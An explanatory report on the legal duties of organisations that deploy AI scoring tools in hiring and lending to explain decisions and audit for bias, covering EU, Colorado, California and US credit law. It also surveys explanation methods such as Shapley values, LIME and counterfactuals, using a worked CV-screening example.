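# Duties of deploying organisations to explain model outputs and audit for bias

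## Who builds the model, who uses it, and who must answer for it

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains on broad data and many other organisations adapt to their own uses. The most relevant here are language models, which take in text and produce text. Employers use them to sort job applications, and lenders, hospitals and public bodies use them in decisions of similar weight. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own decisions or services. An adverse outcome is a decision that denies or worsens someone's access to a job, loan, home, benefit or similar good. The deployer usually did not train the model and often did not build the software around it, but the person who suffers an adverse outcome deals only with the deployer.

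Anti-discrimination law, data protection law and a newer group of AI statutes put duties on deployers. Some require deployers to explain decisions to the people affected. Others require them to check whether the system disadvantages protected groups and, if it does, to stop this from happening. How well a deployer can perform these duties depends a good deal on which parts of the system it can control or see.

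### One application out of 600

In an invented but ordinary case, an employer advertises a job, receives 600 applications, and screens them with a recruiting product bought from a vendor. The vendor built the product on a language model that a third company, the model provider, trained and runs on its own servers. The product sends each application to that model.

An applicant uploads a CV, and the vendor's software converts it to plain text. This step can introduce errors. For example, the dates in a two-column CV may end up attached to the wrong jobs. The software then combines the vendor's standing instructions, the employer's criteria for the post and the CV into a prompt, which is the text the model will process. The employer entered the criteria but has probably never seen the instructions.

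The prompt goes to the model provider with a model identifier, the name a customer uses to request a particular model. Software on the provider's servers splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). From these, the model computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The reply here is a few sentences about the applicant and a score of 6 out of 10. The provider controls the model's parameters and decides which version the identifier refers to. The vendor chooses some settings, including how much randomness to use when picking tokens. Because of this randomness, the same CV may score 6 on one run and 7 on another.

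The vendor's product shows the employer this applicant's score of 6. The employer has set the cut-off at 7. Suppose 150 applicants score 7 or higher and a recruiter reads their CVs. The other 450, including this applicant, get a standard rejection.

A lower cut-off would have changed that result, and so might a cleaner conversion of the CV, a different wording of the criteria, or last month's version of the model. The employer controls the criteria and the cut-off but has little control over the steps between them. No party can see the whole process. The model provider receives the prompt but does not know the cut-off, and the vendor knows its own instructions but cannot inspect the model.

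### What the employer can get at

Customers can reach the hosted model only through the provider's interface. The most basic access lets someone send in text and get text back, which is enough to run experiments. An investigator can submit the same CV a hundred times to see how much the score varies, or change one line and compare the scores. But each reply is a single draw. If a CV scores 7 or more in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), or about 5 percentage points for a borderline case and 100 runs. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more runs of that CV, or many more CVs.

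Some providers also return token probabilities, often only for the few most likely tokens. These show how close the model was to giving a different score. Suppose the model gives one applicant a "6" with probability 0.48, a "7" with probability 0.45 and a "5" with probability 0.07. The expected score, the sum of each score times its probability, is 6.38. Another applicant may have a "6" with probability 0.97. If both receive a printed score of 6 and the employer requires a 7, the first applicant was rejected on close to a coin toss. Probabilities also reveal small shifts. If a different first name on the CV moves the probability of a "7" from 0.45 to 0.40, a single printed score will most likely not show it. When a model writes out reasoning before it scores, the probabilities describe the score given that reasoning, and another run could produce different reasoning and different probabilities.

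Full access means having the model's weights, which are the parameters set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a deployer can run it on its own machines, record its activations, alter them to see what changes, retrain the model, and keep one version unchanged for as long as it likes. This takes hardware and skilled staff, and the weights do not come with the training data. The employer also cannot assume that findings from an open-weight model apply to the hosted one.

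In the running example, the employer may have even less access than the phrase "hosted model" suggests, because it is the vendor's customer and the vendor is the provider's customer. Unless the contract lets it submit test applications, the employer sees only a dashboard with 600 scores and perhaps a sentence or two beside each. This is due more to a purchasing decision than to any technical limit.

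### Explaining a decision, describing a system, auditing its effects

People use "explainability" for several different things. An explanation of one decision covers why this applicant received a 6 and no interview. A description of the system covers the product in general, including what the vendor designed it for, what data went into it and where it tends to fail. From here on, "audit" means an examination of the system's effects on groups of people across many cases, whoever carries it out.

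Colorado's new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, gives separate duties to the company that supplies a system and the organisation that deploys it. The supplier must give the deployer documentation of the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of its training data. After an adverse outcome, the deployer must give the individual a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the technology played in it. The supplier's documentation does not fulfil the deployer's duty, though the deployer may well need it to write the description.

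An employer can also give accurate explanations while using a biased system. Suppose the 600 applicants are 300 women and 300 men, and that 60 women and 90 men reach the cut-off. The employer could send each of the 240 rejected women a true reason, such as a gap in employment, but none of them could tell from her letter that 20% of women passed compared with 30% of men. Finding that difference requires counting results across the whole pool, though the count would not explain why any individual woman was rejected.

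### What counts as bias

Statisticians call any systematic error bias, but the legal concern is narrower. Here, a system or the decision process around it is biased if it disadvantages people because of a protected characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, or puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The definition includes the decision process because deployers' actions can also lead to harmful biases. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, make this point. For example, even if a model scored everyone fairly, an employer's criterion could still screen out most applicants over fifty.

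The definition covers two forms of bias that require different evidence. Different treatment means that a person fares worse because of group membership, as when the same CV scores 7 under a man's name and 6 under a woman's. US lawyers call this disparate treatment, and the closest European concept is direct discrimination. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking rule, regardless of intent. The European counterpart is indirect discrimination. If the model marks down every employment gap equally, and more women than men have gaps because of childcare, there may be disparate impact without any difference in treatment. The pass rates of 20% and 30% would suggest disparate impact but not prove it, since the employer might show that the criterion measures something the job requires.

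A model might add a point for women's names in some applications and subtract one in others, leaving overall pass rates equal while still treating individuals differently. An audit of pass rates alone would miss this.

Free text makes the distinction harder to apply than it was for older scoring formulas. A CV can indicate an applicant's sex without a field for it, for example by listing a women's rowing club. A model that reacts to the club is using something very close to sex itself, and lawyers could argue for either label.

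### The legal names for the three companies

Statutes divide the supply chain differently, and "provider" is the term most likely to mislead. In the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For the recruiting product, this is the vendor. The company that trained the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and has separate duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide to the recent amendments, describes providers simply as developers and deployers as users, which is close to the American vocabulary.

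| In the example | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer only if it made or marketed a component for such a system and knows of the integration |
| Vendor | Provider of the AI system | Developer |
| Employer | Deployer | Deployer |

Under the Colorado General Assembly's act (first row), a company is not a developer if its component ends up in a decision system without its actual knowledge. A firm that sells a general model to thousands of customers through an interface may often be able to claim that it lacked this knowledge. The chain of required documentation would then begin with the vendor, which has to describe the training data only "to the extent known".

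An organisation's role can also change. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it takes a general-purpose system that was not high-risk and uses it for a high-risk purpose. An employer that wrote its own screening prompt for an office chatbot, instead of using a vendor's tool, could therefore have a provider's obligations. Colorado's law is less strict on this point, because an organisation that builds a tool purely for internal use remains a deployer but is not a developer.

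California's rules mainly regulate the business that uses automated decision-making technology to make a significant decision about a consumer, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). In the example, that business is the employer, provided it is large enough. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, puts the revenue threshold at roughly $28 million a year, with alternative tests for companies that handle or sell a lot of personal data. Colorado has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

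The states also differ on how much the software must do before the law applies. California's rules apply when it substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law applies when the output "materially influences" the decision, which includes scoring and ranking if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Both laws cover the decisions on the 450 applicants below the cut-off, because nobody read their CVs. If a recruiter with the authority to change the decisions studied all 600 files and treated the score as one input, the employer would probably be subject only to Colorado's law.

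When a decision turns out to be discriminatory, Colorado's act has courts divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The vendor's share depends on whether the employer used the product in a way the vendor intended, marketed or contracted for. An employer that uses a tool sold for ordering CVs to reject applicants automatically may be solely liable, provided the vendor met its own documentation duties. The act also voids contract terms that shift liability for a party's own discriminatory acts onto the other party, and it provides that using automated technology is no defence.

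### What applies on 6 December 2026

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk systems by use, including sifting job applications. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers.

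The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission wanted the rules to start only once it had confirmed that the standards were available, but the Council and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates. So the 2027 date will hold even if the standards are late again, unless legislators amend the act once more.

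Older products get a further concession. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date comes under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that launched its recruiting product in 2026 could therefore keep selling it into 2028 outside the high-risk regime. Neither the amended article nor the recital that explains it addresses whether replacing the underlying foundation model counts as a significant change of design, though most cases involving products of this sort may depend on the answer.

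Other parts of the AI Act already apply. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, in force since 2 August 2026, and a softened duty to support staff in learning about AI. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, is not in the postponed sections. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether the right has any force yet. Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply regardless of this timetable.

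The next compliance date in the United States is 1 January 2027, in both California and Colorado. California's regulations took effect at the start of 2026, but businesses have until that day to meet the requirements on automated decisions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Colorado's act, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect.

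Colorado's start date is the less certain of the two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of the Grok models, might delay it, though Zweifel-Keegan still gave the date as 1 January on 20 November. The state's attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by then, and had produced an interim draft by 6 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The draft kept the January date. The Chamber's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), reports that the attorney general's office offered only a statement that enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

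The Colorado act applies based on the date of the decision, regardless of when the application came in. If the employer collects its 600 applications in November and sends the 450 rejections before New Year, the act does not apply to them. If it decides in the first week of January, it must send a notice within thirty days to every rejected applicant the act covers.

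## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The employer in the example has 450 rejection letters to send, and their required contents depend on where each applicant lives and what the decision is about. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, while American employers can usually reject an applicant without giving any. In the European Union, the degree of automation matters more than the type of decision.

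### The GDPR and its two leading cases

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. The recitals give online recruiting without human involvement as an example, which fits the 450 applications nobody read.

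The right to an explanation comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. If the applicant asks, the employer must confirm that it uses automated decision-making and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences for her. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision. The GDPR mentions the latter only in a recital, and recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled most of the question.

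*SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how it had scored her, the agency gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender does not know how the score was calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

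An employer's decision to reject a candidate may therefore still fall under Article 22 even when a recruiter makes the final choice, if the recruiter nearly always follows the score. The duty to explain the decision does not necessarily pass to the vendor that supplies the score. SCHUFA was a data controller, meaning that it decided why and how to process the data, whereas recruiting vendors usually process CVs on the employer's instructions. The employer would then owe the explanation while knowing far less about the scoring than SCHUFA did.

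*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data to reach the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change to the input would have changed the output. The court reasoned from the right to contest a decision, which people cannot use effectively unless they understand the decision.

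The court also held that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. A confidentiality clause in the vendor's contract is therefore not enough to justify refusing an applicant's request.

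### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act has any effect yet

Article 86 gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it need not be fully automated. Article 86 would therefore cover the 150 applicants whose CVs the recruiter read, most of whom will also be rejected. Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not cover them if the recruiter weighed the score alongside other factors. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the other 450 applicants would mainly rely on the GDPR.

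Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not cover any decisions until 2 December 2027. It is limited to decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk, has been postponed until then.

An applicant would have an arguable but weak case that Article 86 applies independently of Article 6 because the annex already lists recruiting systems. Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, so a court that accepted this argument would have to enforce the right without one of its limits. It would also be requiring explanations from deployers sixteen months before vendors must supply the documentation that helps to produce them. Even after December 2027, many applicants could be left without the right, because the concession for products already on the market limits how far the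 whole act applies to those products.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Stating that she fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the employer's 6 out of 10 were a credit score, a letter stating only that the applicant needed a 7 would break the rule.

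Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, the lender may not leave out a principal one, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed:

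shortfall on a factor = average points of those who just passed − the applicant's points

Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of employment and 40 for income. Applicants who just passed average 35 and 45. The shortfalls are 25 and 5, so length of employment is the first reason to list. This works because an ordinary scorecard adds up separate points for each factor. A language model that writes a score of "6" doesn't give points for each factor, so a lender using one would have to estimate how much each factor contributed.

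In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. The bureau also warned lenders against picking the nearest item from its sample checklist if that was not the real reason. The circulars are now a doubtful guide to the bureau's working policy, because it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and announced that it would use guidance more sparingly. The duty to give reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, not from the circulars, and applicants can sue to enforce it.

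The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers decisions based partly or wholly on a consumer report, such as a credit file or a background check from a reporting agency. A lender must disclose the credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. An employer must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her, so she can dispute errors in it. If the model reads only CVs, the act does not apply to the 600 applications unless the vendor's score itself counts as a consumer report, which is contested.

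### California

California requires businesses to give notice before they use the technology and a fuller account afterwards to anyone who asks. The notice covers the categories of personal information that affect the output, what the output looks like, and whether it is the sole factor in the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business that receives a request must then disclose the system's specific purpose, how it processed that person's information (including the parameters and the result), the output, and how the business used it. Businesses do not have to reveal trade secrets.

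A rejected applicant in California could learn that she scored 6, that the cut-off was 7 and that no one read her CV. Whether she would learn why she scored 6 depends on how much the employer can find out about the processing. The employer need not write to her about any of this unless she asks.

The state's Civil Rights Council has separate regulations on automated decision systems in employment, which were due to take effect in October 2025. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they mainly clarify that existing discrimination law covers such systems, so an applicant who wants an explanation would look to the privacy regulations.

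### Colorado's act and the rules under it

Colorado's act requires the deployer to write to each affected person, whether or not they ask. The letter must describe the decision and the technology's role, and set out the person's rights. It must also give a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used, so far as the developer has supplied this information. The deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it is withholding something. The act does not require the deployer to submit the secret to an authority first, as EU law does.

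The act's list of what the letter must contain does not include principal reasons. That requirement came from the rules the attorney general had to write. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the state filed its proposed rules on 11 August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, required deployers to state the principal reasons accurately and specifically. If a reason rested on a score, the letter had to disclose the score and the data behind it, and if it rested on an inference, the letter had to identify the inference. In the draft's example, an employer that rejects someone because its system inferred her socioeconomic status from her work history and location has to tell her so.

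The draft also provided that a deployer does not comply if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision or cannot accurately give the principal reasons. This is close to the federal bureau's position on lenders, but it would cover jobs, housing and public benefits as well. An employer that could not explain the 6 would have to find a method that could explain it, or stop using the score to make the decision.

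The department revised the draft in October and adopted rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) reports in the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the adopted rules keep the thirty-day disclosure, including the role the tool played. Deployers get fifteen days to answer a request for further information. The August draft would have required that information immediately online, or within ten business days by post or email. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also expressly treat loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. The August wording on reasons, inferences and inability to explain shows what the department was aiming for, but it predates two revisions, so a deployer should check each of these requirements against the November text.

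The November rules are not final either, and a court order in xAI's lawsuit has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling, as Staney notes. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must allow sixty days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless it is knowing or repeated. An applicant who gets a useless letter cannot sue over it under this act, but she can still sue for discrimination.

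### Objections from both sides

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained in October about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply. The October draft required deployers to name their sources of personal data, including upstream sources, and presumed that they know what their vendors use. In the US Chamber of Commerce's submission, Crenshaw argued that this is infeasible for organisations with many suppliers and that identifying categories of sources should be enough. He added that the act's reference to categories would be pointless if deployers had to name every source.

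The act lists "sources" separately from "categories", which supports the department. The duty is also easy to meet in the running example, because the only sources are the applicant and her own CV. It becomes a burden when a vendor adds purchased data to each profile, but the applicant then has the most reason to want the sources named, since she has no other way of knowing where an error came from.

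The Chamber's other main objection was to disclosing scores, which Crenshaw said could help people reverse-engineer a model and commit fraud. One score reveals very little, and American lenders have disclosed credit scores for years. The concern is more serious for a model that reads free text, because someone could submit hundreds of invented CVs and learn from the scores which phrases raise them. That risk is a reason to limit bulk requests, but a weak reason to hide a score from the person it concerns. In its October draft, the department kept scores among the data a person can request but confirmed that nobody can demand that a score be corrected.

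Civil-society groups thought the rules too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called them a positive step but warned, with two consumer and children's groups, that deployers could still use several provisions to avoid responsibility. One possible example, in the August draft, let an employer that sends notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act skip the Colorado letter if those notices included the instructions for further information and the explanation of rights. In the draft's illustration, 77 of 87 applicants miss out on an interview and get such notices. Federal law does not require these notices to state why the employer rejected an applicant, so an employer could have avoided giving principal reasons by buying a background report. The Colorado act itself gives this kind of relief only to creditors whose notices also meet the state's requirements.

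Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, that makes the most useful criticism for anyone designing an explanation. An applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. If the employer tells her that it counted four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, she can dispute the record, the criterion or the inference. Thornhill also separates the factors behind the system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. The employer's reason for the cut-off of 7 may be that its recruiter had time for only 150 CVs. The August draft required less, accepting "credit score and length of employment", and even "health condition information", as specific enough.

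### Two letters to the same applicant

The duties also differ in what triggers them and how quickly the deployer must act.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A request about a solely automated decision | One month, extendable by two |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A request about a decision based on a listed high-risk system | None stated |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit or similar action | Usually 30 days from the completed application |
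| Fair Credit Reporting Act, employment | A planned rejection based on a consumer report | Copy of the report before the decision |
| California | Use of the technology, then a request | Notice before use; 45 days for a request, extendable by 45 |
| Colorado | An adverse outcome that the technology materially influenced | 30 days; 15 more for further information on request |

Suppose the job is in payroll, the advertisement asked for two years' experience, and the applicant lives in Colorado. Many employers would send something like this:

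> Thank you for applying to join our payroll team. After careful consideration of a very strong field, we have decided not to take your application further. We use modern tools, including AI, to help us assess candidates against our internal standards.

This letter would not comply. It describes the decision but leaves out the system's role, which was to decide the outcome alone. "Careful consideration" is misleading, because nobody opened the CV. The letter also does not mention further information or the applicant's rights, both of which the act requires it to cover. Under the August draft, the reference to internal standards would also not count as a reason, and the employer would have to disclose the score.

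A letter written to meet the August draft could be almost as short:

> We have decided not to interview you for our payroll position. An automated system scored your application 6 out of 10. We rejected all applications that scored below 7, and no member of staff read yours. You received this score mainly because the system counted seven months of payroll experience, and we asked for two years. It calculated this from the job titles and dates in your CV. The page linked below gives the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. You can also use the page to request your data, correct mistakes, and ask for a review by someone with the authority to change our decision.

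Suppose the applicant has three years of payroll experience, but the vendor's software matched the dates in her two-column CV to the wrong jobs. If the employer tells her it counted "seven months" of payroll experience, she will probably spot the mistake immediately. If it cites only "employment history", she will learn almost nothing.

For an applicant in the EU, the employer might add that two years of recorded experience would have raised the score to 7. Before saying so, it should correct the dates on the CV and score it many times, because scores vary between runs. If the original CV already gets a 7 in nearly half the runs, chance played a large part in the rejection, and a letter that mentions only the missing experience overstates how much that experience mattered.

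### Four tests for a technical method

Together, these laws set four tests for any method of explaining a model's output, though no single law imposes all four in full.

The explanation has to be specific to the person. A vendor may know that relevant experience is usually the most important factor across thousands of CVs, but this does not establish what lowered one applicant's score. The reason also has to be detailed enough, as "seven months of payroll experience" is. Some regulators accept "employment history", although it is not much use to the applicant.

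An explanation must be understandable to someone without technical training. A table showing how much each of 900 words in a CV influenced the result would fail for the same reason that the formula failed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But if forty details each moved the score slightly, a letter that names only the top two omits most of the cause. Regulation B's recommended limit of four reasons does not solve this problem.

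The explanation should also let the applicant challenge the decision by correcting a fact, disputing an inference or objecting to the criterion. This is different from advice on how to do better next time. For example, learning that she would have scored 8 if she were ten years younger would not help her with her next application, but it would be strong evidence in a discrimination claim.

Finally, the explanation has to be accurate, meaning that the reasons it gives must be the ones that produced the score. Researchers call such an explanation faithful. Accuracy is the hardest requirement to check from outside, because a false reason can meet the other three. The vendor's dashboard may show "limited payroll experience" beside the 6, and the employer could copy that into a clear, specific letter that the applicant can dispute. If the model actually lowered her score because of a career break,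 her appeal would address the wrong reason.

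## Explanations computed from a model's inputs and outputs

The vendor's dashboard shows the reason "limited payroll experience" beside the applicant's score of 6. An employer that can submit test applications could check this reason by editing her CV and having it scored again. Counterfactual explanations, like the one the court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, build on this idea. So does feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the output, such as minus one point for a career break.

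Most of these methods need only inputs and outputs, so a vendor or an employer can use them on a hosted model. The exceptions are gradient methods, a type of feature attribution that also needs the model's weights. An employer that sees only the dashboard cannot use any of these methods and would have to ask the vendor to run them.

### Dividing a score between the parts of a CV

The simplest attribution method is to delete one part of a CV and see how far the score falls. This can mislead when parts overlap. If a CV mentions a degree twice, deleting either mention alone may leave the score unchanged, so both would get an attribution of zero even though the degree mattered.

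Shapley values deal with this by testing combinations. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the parts of the CV, called features, and the winnings are the score. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the formula for the share of feature *i*:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are *n* features, S is a set of features that does not include *i*, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only the features in S. The second bracket is how much the score changes when feature *i* is added to S. The sum covers every such set, and the first bracket weights these changes so that the result is their average over every order of adding the features one by one.

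Suppose another product scores CVs out of 100, and the employer wants to know how much an applicant's experience and university contributed to her score of 80. The employer tries two ways of removing a feature. The first deletes the passage about it, and the second replaces that passage with one from a typical applicant's CV.

| What the model sees of her own CV | Score with deletion | Score with replacement |
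|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 50 |
| Experience only | 60 | 75 |
| University only | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

With deletion, experience adds 20 points if it comes first (40 to 60) and 30 if it comes after university (50 to 80), so its Shapley value is 25. University adds 10 or 20 points, so its Shapley value is 15. The two values sum to 40, the difference in score between the full CV and the one with neither feature. Deleting one feature at a time from the full CV would credit experience with 30 points and university with 20, a total of 50, which is 10 more than that difference.

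With replacement, experience gets 27.5 points and university only 2.5. Both results are correct, because her university adds 15 points compared with no university but is hardly better than a typical applicant's.

The choice between deletion and replacement can change the reason given in a rejection letter, even when the applicant, the model and the score are the same. Suppose the cut-off is 85, and the employer uses the lenders' method of comparing the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. With deletion, those people might average 30 points for experience and 15 for university. She is 5 points short on experience, so the employer would cite that. With replacement, they might average 27.5 and 7.5, and the employer would cite her university instead.

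*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field, concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), changing the point of comparison can make a relevant feature irrelevant. A rejected applicant's CV is probably better compared with other applicants' CVs than with a blank page, because she was competing against those applicants.

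### LIME and gradient methods

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around a single case. The user creates perhaps 500 versions of the CV with random parts missing, scores them all, and gives more weight to the versions closest to the original. Software then finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the scores:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if that part is present and 0 if it is missing, and the b values are the explanation. With the deletion scores above, if each version missing one feature gets half the weight of the full CV and the version missing both gets a quarter, LIME assigns 26.7 points to experience and 16.7 to university. With equal weights it would assign 25 and 15, the same as the Shapley values. In either case, a sum of separate contributions cannot show that the two features are worth 10 points more together than separately.

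Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Software can compute this for the whole input in one backward pass through the model. Gradients can also be computed for text, because a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. But slightly changing the numbers for "payroll" gives numbers that match no word, and the effect of that change may be a poor guide to what the model would output without the word.

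Integrated Gradients, a common refinement, adds up the gradients on the way from a neutral input x′ to the real input x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

Here f is the model's output, *j* is one of the input numbers, and α runs from 0 to 1. Like Shapley values, the results sum to the difference between two outputs and depend on the choice of comparison.

An employer without access to a hosted model's weights has reason not to explain a different model in its place, even one that does the same job. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) computed Shapley values for four open-weight language models on three financial prediction tasks, and for LightGBM, a conventional model trained on the same data. On average, the language models and LightGBM agreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction for only 55% to 60% of features,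 when chance would give about 50%.

### What changes when the input is a long text

Months of experience is one column in a table, but in a CV a feature could be a word, a sentence, a section or a fact that appears in several places. Single words are too numerous and often mean little alone. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses sentences, which are easier to read. Facts are closest to what a rejection letter needs, but someone has to find every passage that conveys them. If the cover letter also mentions three years in payroll, deleting the CV's employment section does not remove that experience.

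Removing part of a document also creates inputs that the model would rarely receive. A CV with no employment section may score badly because it looks unfinished, and the method would then attribute the lower score to the missing experience. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution must predict the effect of real changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on the kind of altered input used in the test. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the first condition and removal methods fail the second.

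Deleting passages also can't show the effect of something missing from an application, which is often why employers reject people. If the applicant lacks a payroll certificate, there is no sentence to delete, so the employer would have to add a certificate and see whether the model's output changes.

The number of model calls also grows quickly. Exact Shapley values require every combination of features, which means 1,024 combinations for ten sections, over a million for twenty sentences, and a 271-digit number for 900 words. Scores also vary between runs, so each combination needs repeating. Ten sections with ten runs per combination would take 10,240 calls, or about 4.6 million for all 450 rejected applicants. In practice, people use a sample. AlMarri and colleagues used four random orderings of 21 features and five comparison values per step, for about 440 calls per case.

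Naudot and colleagues studied the effect of randomness in theory and in tests on GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted model from 2025, using lists of four to ten medical symptoms. If the model can answer differently each time it sees the same combination, the shares may not add up to the total. Storing the first answer and reusing it makes them add up again, but also makes the system look more consistent than it is. For an applicant near the cut-off, this would hide that another run might have put her above it.

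### Finding the smallest change that would have helped

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed telling people the smallest change that would have given them the outcome they wanted. For the running example, where the cut-off is 7, the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 7

where x is the original CV, x′ an edited one, f the score and d a measure of the distance between the two.

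The employer could start with a list of 20 realistic edits, such as a longer spell in payroll or an extra certificate. It scores each edit several times and tries pairs if no single edit changes the outcome. Testing all 20 single edits and 190 pairs 20 times each takes 4,200 calls. For months of experience, the employer can keep halving the gap between a value that fails and one that passes, assuming more experience never lowers the score. This search may still miss a smaller change that isn't on the list. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, could find the true smallest change because their tasks had few possible inputs. In one task, they had models predict income for all 1,920 combinations of age and education.

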